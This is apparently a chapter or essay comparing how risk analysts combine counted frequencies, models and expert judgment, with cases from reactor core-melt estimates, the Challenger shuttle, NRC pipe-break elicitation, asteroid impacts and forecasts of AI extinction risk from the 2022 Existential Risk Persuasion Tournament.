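In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agreed that there is little evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity.) But he accepted that subjective expert assessment may be the best evidence available, and objected to asking experts only for a probability. He recommended two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

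Lohn illustrated Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one. The person might estimate the probability as 1/3, since one of the three sides they have seen has a star, but this assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If each unseen side had a 1/2 chance of having a star, the probability would be 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. Belief and Plausibility do not depend on such assumptions.

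Lohn suggested recording an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Tonn and Stiefel had already considered a similar method for extinction. In Beard and colleagues' example of that method, evidence of human adaptability supports survival for the next 1,000 years to degree 0.3 and extinction to degree 0.1. In Lohn's terms, extinction then has a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

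Lohn used the three numbers to reinterpret a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He calculated probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance (I). The sceptics' estimate could then come from C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group's from C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both groups would see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they knew. Lohn did not claim that the groups really thought this, because nobody had asked them. Their arguments suggest that the concerned group did see more evidence for catastrophe.

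Lohn's formula for probability, C/(C + N), gives odd results when an expert has no evidence on one side. An expert with C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.8 has weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 1, though nobody would call that expert certain. The formula is therefore unreliable when ignorance is greatest, which is when Lohn most wanted to use the three numbers.

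Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Lohn imagined one expert who is 15 per cent confident of catastrophe and another who is 20 per cent confident. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent mean. If they mean confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Ronald Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

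| What the analyst takes the remainder to mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |

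Two short statements can thus yield a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's choices. Both rules also require the experts to have independent evidence, so Lohn recommended logarithmic pooling instead for experts who have read the same articles about AI. This method works more like an average and gives a Belief of about 0.05 for the two experts who are 30 per cent reliable.

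Lohn acknowledged that results can vary with the choice of rule and can even be paradoxical. He also admitted that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may state them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice with them. His main aim was clearer communication. He advised policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

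Narayanan and Kapoor would probably welcome these questions, since they wanted forecasters to explain the evidence behind their numbers. They also recommended a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why the same probability can deserve more or less confidence. They thought that forecasts of AI risk lacked a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk varied widely. But the two approaches conflict over policy. Lohn expected that high Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy, though a Plausibility of 0.998 can mean merely that somebody has almost no evidence against a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a government needs evidence for a catastrophe before it restricts people's freedom.

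## Whether risk analysts ever kept the three kinds apart

Most risk estimates used in practice combine all three kinds. The engineer with two backup pumps counted how often one pump failed, judged what share of those failures would affect both, and used a model to calculate the rest. Whether analysts kept frequencies, models and judgment apart therefore depends on the stage of the work, and each stage has to be checked separately.

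A case passes the inputs test if a reader can tell which numbers were counted, which were calculated and which were judged. It passes the results test if the analysts published a separate answer from each kind, along with any combined answer. It passes the decisions test if the people who used the estimate treated it differently because of its source, for instance by allowing a wider margin for an opinion than for a count. The pump engineer passes the inputs test if she records that the 5 per cent share was a judgment, but she fails the results test if she reports only the final figure of 6 in 10,000. Actuaries deliberately fail the results test when they use a credibility formula to blend a factory's record with its class rate, because a customer can pay only one premium.

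### A core-melt rate from Bayes's theorem

In the mid-1970s engineers had about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which was evidence only against high melt rates. A record of 400 reactor-years would have had the same limitation. If cores melt at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the probability of no melt in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). For 400 reactor-years, this probability falls to 1 in 20 when 400λ = 3, or λ = 0.0075, so a record that long would be evidence only against rates above about 0.75 per cent a year. Testing the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 to the same standard would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

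Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, tried to get more out of a short record by adding other evidence. They began with 310 American reactor-years, in which no core had melted, and counted a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama as 0.03 of a melt. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study as the opinion of one expert. Having considered the study's critics, they judged that its most probable rate was ten times too low. Bayes's theorem combines the two by multiplication:

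λ^(−0.88) e^(−120λ) × λ e^(−6,667λ) = λ^0.12 e^(−6,787λ).

The first term on the left comes from the reactor record, and the second comes from the corrected study. A curve of the form λ^a e^(−bλ) peaks at a/b and has a mean of (a + 1)/b. The most probable rate is therefore 0.12/6,787, or 1.8 melts in 100,000 reactor-years, and the mean rate is 1.12/6,787, or about 17 in 100,000.

Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, identified the error. Observing x melts in T reactor-years contributes a term λ^x e^(−λT). The term for the corrected Reactor Safety Study was therefore equivalent to one melt in 6,667 reactor-years, which is reasonable, but the term for the reactor record was equivalent to minus 0.88 melts in 120 reactor-years. The negative number nearly cancelled the one melt, so the most probable rate was close to the study's original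 figure, which Apostolakis and Mosleh had just judged to be ten times too low.

The statistician Harry Martz had a different objection. In *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979), he argued that they had swapped the roles of data and opinion. He thought opinion belonged in the starting distribution and observed events in the term that updates it. Swapping the two doesn't change the result by itself, because they are multiplied together. Martz got a different answer because he entered the record as zero melts in 310 reactor-years. He later fixed an arithmetic error from his first attempt in a *Corrigendum*.

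| Source | Most probable rate | Mean rate | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | 1.8 | 17 | 50 |
| Martz and Easterling | 14 | 29 | 68 |

The rates are melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980), in *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"*, conceded that their starting distribution had given too much weight to very low rates, but they refused to call the data objective and the opinions subjective. They held that "coherence is objectivity", meaning that analysts are objective when they state all their judgments as numbers and make them consistent. Their earlier reply to Martz gave an example of how much judgment goes into counting. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute looked at the same experience with scrams, the emergency shutdowns of reactors. The NRC counted one failure in 7,908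 trials, while one of the institute's readings was no failures in 114,332 tests.

The paper passes the inputs test, since Easterling could not have found the minus 0.88 without its formulas. It fails the other two. In February 1979 Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, cited the combined estimate to Congress in support of his own results. Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed out that he had quoted only their upper limit, and had warned that others might have made different judgments. Even so, the estimate was weak support for the study because it relied heavily on the study's own opinion, which it gave the weight of 6,667 reactor-years, against 310 years of actual operation.

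### The *Challenger* estimates

NASA had all three kinds of evidence about the space shuttle before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared the estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He wrote that the official responsible for safety at the launch range had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so its risk from them was twice that of a single rocket.

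Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 64 per cent if each flight has a 1 in 25 chance of failure, 22 per cent if the chance is 1 in 100, and 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

Opinions about the main engines differed just as widely. NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre estimated a failure probability of 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100, and management 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own estimate by combining a count with a guess. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that there might be at least one more surprise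 in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, he put the probability at 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

NASA also had a model, a curve that analysts had fitted to predict how deeply hot gas would erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Some of the measured depths were twice what the curve predicted, and others were half. Because the rings had eroded through only a third of their radius, officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

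This case passes all three tests, although it took an accident to bring the results together. It also shows that people can treat the kinds differently and still treat them badly. NASA officials defended their low figures by saying that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" and uncrewed ones on "numerical probability usage". IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". These officials knew the difference between counts and opinions and preferred opinions. Feynman noticed that they also appealed to history when it suited them, and he asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the managers' judgment was so far from the engineers'.

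After thirty years of shuttle flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, combined the kinds again. It recalculated the risk of earlier flights using the agency's latest risk model and lessons from the flights since. A news report reposted on collectSPACE gave the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. At those odds, NASA had about a 7 per cent chance of reaching the 25th flight without a loss. The figures are a model's retrospective estimates, so they do not prove that the early flights were so dangerous, but they are much closer to the old rocket record than to management's estimate.

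In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely found that new rockets generally have failed on their early flights far more often than risk models predicted, because the models usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already removed. Cross and Vesely recommended starting from the flight records of earlier rockets. Vesely was not hostile to models, as he had been the first author of the *Fault Tree Handbook*.

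### Pipes that have never broken

American regulations require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a complete break of its largest pipe. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented case of such a break from any of the causes it reviewed. The NRC wanted to know how often to expect breaks of different sizes so that it could decide whether to relax the rule. It questioned a panel of twelve experts, using a procedure adapted partly from NUREG-1150, and published the resulting estimates in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), or NUREG-1829.

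Some members of the panel first calculated break rates for a few well-defined cases, using either operating experience, such as past cracks and leaks, or fracture mechanics, which predicts how cracks grow in metal. Each expert then chose one of these cases as an anchor and judged how many times more or less often other pipes would break. For small breaks, most of the experts who explained their choice preferred the anchors based on operating experience.

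For the smallest breaks there was a record to compare with the panel's answers.

| Small breaks, per reactor per year | Operating record | Panel's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 5.5 in 10,000 | 6.5 in 10,000 |
| Pressurized-water reactors, steam generator tubes | 32 in 10,000 | 37 in 10,000 |
| Pressurized-water reactors, everything else | 4 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 |

The gap in the last row was deliberate, because the experts expected a form of corrosion cracking to cause more failures than it had so far. For the largest pipes in pressurized-water reactors, the panel's mean estimate was 2.9 in 100 million, which could not be checked against any record. The experts disagreed more about larger pipes, and the uncertainty about the panel's view spanned up to three orders of magnitude.

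The method of averaging therefore mattered more than anything else the NRC varied. If three experts estimate a rate at 1, 10 and 10,000 in a billion, the ordinary mean is about 3,300 in a billion, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 46. The NRC used the geometric mean, which stays close to the middle of the panel's estimates, for its summary estimates, but declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose.

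NUREG-1829 keeps the three kinds partly separate in its inputs, since the experts recorded their starting points and reasons. Its summary table does not keep them separate, because it lists rates supported by a record in the same columns as rates that rest on extrapolation. The NRC staff separated them better when choosing the pipe size for a proposed new rule. They started from conservative results for breaks expected once in 100,000 years, then also considered operating experience, the layout of the pipes and the stability of the regulations, according to the NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025). Apostolakis, who had once argued that all these inputs were subjective, chaired the advisory meeting that reviewed the study, according to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007).

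The NRC later commissioned a check that appears to separate the kinds cleanly. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) reports one estimate from fracture mechanics and another from operating experience up to 2024. The two were similar, and the rates of larger breaks estimated from experience were at least ten times lower than the NUREG-1829 panel's.

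But nobody can count large breaks that have not happened. The researchers counted cracks and leaks, and multiplied their rate by the probability that a crack or leak becomes a break. They got that probability by dividing the 2008 panel's break rate by the old rate of cracks and leaks:

new break rate = new crack rate × (panel's break rate ÷ old crack rate).

The lower result therefore shows that pipes now crack less often. It does not test the panel's opinion of how often a crack becomes a break, because that opinion is one of its inputs. The fracture calculation is a more independent check, but for one large pipe no simulated history contained a break, so the researchers could give only an upper limit, as with a real record of zero melts.

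### Asteroids and climate

The risk of a global catastrophe from an asteroid strike is often given as an example of a well-founded number, and round figures show what goes into it. Astronomers estimate from telescope surveys that about 900 asteroids at least a kilometre across pass near Earth's orbit. Based on calculated orbits, each has on average roughly a 2 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a year. Multiplying the two gives about one impact every 550,000 years, and craters on the Moon and Earth offer a rough check. The energy of an impact is calculated from physics as half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. A rock a kilometre wide with a density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, moving at 20 kilometres a second, releases as much energy as 65,000 megatons of TNT.

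Nobody has observed how much energy an impact needs to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide, so scientists have had to judge it. They commonly put the threshold at an asteroid between one and two kilometres wide. Asteroids wider than two kilometres are only about a fifth as common as those wider than one, so raising the threshold from one to two kilometres changes the estimated frequency of such an impact from once in 550,000 years to once in about 2.8 million.

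Surveys have also lowered the estimated risk for the next century. They have found about 95 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids, and none of those has a significant chance of hitting Earth in that time. The 45 or so still undiscovered together have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of producing an impact, whereas before the surveys the figure would have been 1 in 5,600. The separate parts of this calculation are easy to see, and scientists can report impact rates by size without committing themselves to a threshold. Decision makers acted on the part they could improve when NASA set out in 1998 to find 90 per cent of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which covered the lower end of the judged range.

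Climate scientists did the opposite. In 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors a common scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Authors use the same words whether a likelihood comes from statistical analysis, models or the elicited views of experts. A separate scale expresses confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, somewhat like Keynes's weight of evidence. The IPCC also asks authors to leave a traceable account of their reasoning.

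A politician who reads only "likely" cannot tell which kind of estimate it is based on. But the IPCC's next major report shows the reason for using one scale. Its climate models gave a range of future warming that contained 90 per cent of their results. The IPCC called that range only "likely" because it judged that the models might share errors, so reporting the 90 per cent figure unaltered would have overstated its confidence.

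| Case | Inputs separate? | Results separate? | Treated differently in decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-melt rate (1979) | Yes | No | No |
| Shuttle estimates | Yes | Yes, after the accident | Yes, but managers preferred opinion to the record |
| Pipe breaks (2008) | Partly | Only for small breaks | Partly |
| Asteroid strikes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| IPCC likelihoods | In the supporting text | No | Not from the likelihood word alone |

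Cases fail the results test most often, usually because somebody needed the result as a single figure or word. The decisions test is nearly as hard to pass, because people can hardly treat the kinds of estimate differently once they are combined into one number.

### Melted cores, predicted and observed

The clearest separation comes from comparing the number of reactor cores that melted with the number analysts predicted. Estimates from the 1970s did not draw on later accidents, so the later record can test them. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered large core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The comparison uses the mean rates from the earlier table because a mean is the right figure for predicting a total.

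| Estimate | Mean rate per reactor-year | Melts expected in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | 1 in 6,000 | 3.3 |
| Martz and Easterling | 1 in 3,500 | 5.7 |
| Observed | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

The record of core melts casts serious doubt on the Reactor Safety Study if each melt is counted separately, but hardly any if each accident is. Critics had judged the study too optimistic, and the total of five melts seems to support them. If the true rate were 1 in 11,000 and melts were independent, five or more would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. But three of those melts happened at Fukushima, where one tsunami cut off the cooling to all three cores. Counted as accidents, the total is three, and three or more would occur about 27 per cent of the time. Five is the right number for estimating the average rate per reactor,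 while three is better for asking whether chance could explain the result.

The count depends on other choices too. The Reactor Safety Study examined two American power stations, and Chernobyl's reactor was of a very different design. Leaving it out would also mean leaving out the years that reactors like it ran safely. Counting every reactor in which a little fuel melted would give more than five.

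Even the count of core melts was once wrong. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (1984), the physicist Harold Lewis, who had led the review of the Reactor Safety Study, updated the study's estimate believing that no core had yet melted. This lowered the mean by a factor of 2 to 4. Engineers who examined the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island later established that about half of its core had melted. In one of Martz's versions of the Reactor Safety Study, counting one melt instead of none in 310 reactor-years would raise the mean from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 5,700.

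### What mixing leaves of the distinction

Apostolakis and Mosleh were right that no input is free of judgment, as the scram records and the melted cores show. Their position suggests that the kinds are not worth separating, since counting requires judgment and Bayes's theorem accepts opinions and records in the same form. But their exchange with Easterling is a good reason to keep the inputs visible. If he had seen only the figure of 17 in 100,000, he would have had no basis for objecting beyond disliking it. Because he could see what each source contributed, he could show which one was wrong, and they agreed with him.

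*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* calls it essential to distinguish experts' estimates from observed frequencies, partly because people tend to be too confident in their own probabilities. The NRC corrected for this overconfidence when it widened the ranges given by the most confident members of its pipe panel. It could do so only because it knew that the ranges were opinions, since the same correction would have made no sense for a count of broken tubes.

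In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (2010), Aven and Zio argued that where knowledge is poor, many of the people affected will not accept a probability that rests on the analysts' own judgment. Those people may want the uncertainties set out without added assumptions that nobody can prove right or wrong. This argument does not require separate estimates from frequencies, models and expert judgment, and one or more of these may not exist. For example, there was no frequency estimate for the largest pipe breaks, and a fault tree without failure rates gives no number.

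A finished estimate that mixes the three kinds doesn't fit into any one of them, but the distinction is still useful for its parts. The asteroid figure combines a count, an orbital calculation and an opinion about harvests, and each needs different evidence to improve it. More telescopes helped with the count but could not help with the threshold, which depends on the opinion about harvests.

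## Whether expert judgment is a ground of its own

The asteroid estimate includes an opinion about harvests because scientists had no count or calculation to use instead. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an opinion cannot fill such a gap without an inductive or deductive basis. People who run formal elicitations trust judgment more, as long as somebody has tested it on questions with known answers.

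The standby pump shows how both views could be right. The maintenance man's reasons for his figure of 1 in 300, such as the wet winter and the odd noise, are inductive, even if he could not write them down. The engineer did not hear the noise, so her reason for accepting his number is that she trusts him. If he has made several hundred such predictions and the pumps failed about as often as he said, she can use his number without knowing how he reached it. Her reason is inductive too, but it rests on his past predictions rather than on pumps that stood through wet winters. Knight had treated a manager's past decisions as a class in the same way.

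So tested judgment gives the engineer a ground even when she has no pump records or fault tree of her own, though it still depends on a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for this, calling track records invaluable in forecasting geopolitical events. The two sides disagree mainly about whether success on questions that people can check is a reason to trust answers that nobody can check.

### What the tests found

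Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions from their own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies that used it between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05 (the highest possible is 1), and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert scored above 0.05. All 320 were established in their fields, so reputation is a poor substitute for a test. Colleagues' opinions are no better, since Colson and Cooke cited a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

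Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They tested whether giving more weight to the better performers improves a panel's answers. To avoid judging the weights by the questions that produced them, they set the weights using about four-fifths of each study's questions and tested the panel on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight. The performance-weighted panel scored better than the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights made no difference, the probability of at least 42 successes would be less than 1 in 5 million.

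Performance weighting improved on equal weighting because its ranges were narrower and much more informative. Its average calibration score on the test questions was slightly lower, 0.43 against 0.54.

The researchers also compared averaging the experts' best guesses with combining their whole distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Over 570 predictions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as combining the distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13 per cent larger than performance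 weights, so most of the gain came from asking the experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

Cooke and his co-authors then checked whether the differences between experts were only luck, such as a tired expert or an awkward set of questions. For each study they shuffled the answers to every question among the panel's members 1,000 times and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed that of 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty about questions in one field.

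Other researchers had mixed results when they removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the panel on the removed question. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but none in a larger one.

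Colson and Cooke objected that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads and another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail to test the panel on it, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. Removing a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way, so the panel always gives the removed result a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5.

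The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the classical model and has co-written much of the research that supports it. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke, 2025) analysed the same 49 studies using five measures of accuracy. Four favoured performance weights, and the researchers thought the fifth overlooked important biases. This makes it less likely that the advantage depends on Cooke's own way of scoring, but the analysis adds no new experts or questions.

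### From seed questions to the real ones

In all these tests, the researchers judged experts by seed questions, because the quantities people want to know rarely become known. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the Great Lakes in which nine experts estimated what fishing and other activities would have been worth if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species, a value nobody can observe. The seed questions were about the same activities in 2006, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed, and annual reports later supplied the answers. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. The researchers gave all the weight to two of the nine and used their answers to estimate losses of about $138 million a year.

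Accepting this figure means believing that people who were good at estimating the 2006 catch are also good at estimating the catch in a history that did not happen. That is plausible, because the lakes, fish and fishing boats are largely the same. Cooke and his co-authors noted that their cross-validation might not extend to the real questions if the differences between experts came from something peculiar to the seed questions. The shuffling test makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

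Analysts avoid general-knowledge seed questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and an expert's score on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point by arguing that a forecaster's record of calling many elections correctly is no reason to believe that forecaster's prediction, made without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

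Colson and Cooke also thought some questions unsuitable for elicitation. An ideal question is about something people could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. A bad one is about something with no related measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. They added that there may be no experts at predicting an outcome that depends heavily on what people do. Extinction from AI depends on what companies and governments do, and nobody has measured anything closely related to it. By these criteria it is a poor subject for elicitation, so the success of Cooke's method elsewhere is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

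### The 2022 tournament

The main evidence about forecasts of AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts on particular risks. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

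They disagreed widely about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters said 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a high estimate from an AI expert was at least 100 times a low one from a superforecaster. That comparison uses opposite ends of the two groups, whose medians differ by a factor of only about eight. But the AI experts' own upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of 48.

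Expert judgments can be useful even when they differ widely. The earthquake experts disagreed too, and the nuclear regulator learned from their disagreement how little anyone knew. But a government that wants to restrict AI because the risk is 3 per cent needs a reason to prefer that figure to 0.38 per cent, and the tournament's debates did not produce one. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

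Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers partly rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that participants in later rounds, who know the published medians, might move towards them because they expect everyone else to. Estimates could then converge even though nobody had learned anything.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted these figures at all should trust the superforecasters, because earlier research had found them better than subject experts. The new results don't support that preference, and on AI the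 superforecasters did worse than the experts. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
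| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and faster progress in climate technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But taking the median cancels errors only when people err in different directions, and nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that forecasters of AI risk might share biases. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend.

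The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the results so far do not help in choosing between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. They do not prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term risks, because participants differed little in skill and most of the 38 questions were not about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

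### How many questions expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that even a very long track record could not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagined a forecaster F who always states the true probability of an event, and a forecaster G who does the same but never states one below 1 per cent. Assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they asked how many questions F and G must answer before F has a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

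The number of questions needed depends partly on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If G says 1 per cent and the event doesn't happen, G's penalty is 0.0001, while a forecaster who said one in a million gets a penalty of practically zero. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that F and G would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They concluded that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from track records.

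Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. F may then lose because its questions happened to have more surprising outcomes, and this luck is far larger than the tiny penalties that separate the two. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 per cent of them, so the luck on those cancels out. A rough calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how much difference this makes.

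Let p be the true probability and ε the lowest probability that G will state, here 0.01. G loses to F only when p is below ε, and the expected Brier penalty is then (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, the gap per question is

∫ (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3, with p running from 0 to ε,

and the variance of the gap is about ε⁴/3. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε³/3, and the lead has a standard deviation of √(Nε⁴/3). F has about a 95 per cent chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

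N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 80,000.

With the logarithmic score, the gap and its variance are both about ε²/4, so N is about 10.8/ε², or 110,000. All the useful information comes from the 1 per cent of these questions that concern events rarer than 1 in 100, so an organiser who asked only such questions would need about a hundredth as many.

| How the forecasters are compared | Questions needed, logarithmic score | Questions needed, Brier score |
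|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions, of every probability | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same questions, all on events rarer than 1 in 100 | About 1,100 | About 800 |

These figures are approximate because they depend on only four to six rare events happening, too few for the normal distribution to be accurate. But they are small enough to show that this kind of exaggeration is detectable. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent with one who puts it at one in a million. If the two disagreed in the same way about 300 other independent events and none happened, the first would look badly wrong, because if each event had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 per cent.

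A weaker version of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point still holds. Forecasting contests rarely include hundreds of questions about very unlikely events, so a good score in an ordinary contest is weak evidence of whether someone exaggerates rare risks. An organiser could collect 1,000 such questions about storms, plane crashes and bank failures, but G might exaggerate those risks and not AI risk, or the reverse. More questions can make up for the rarity of such events, but they can't show whether skill carries over from one subject to another.

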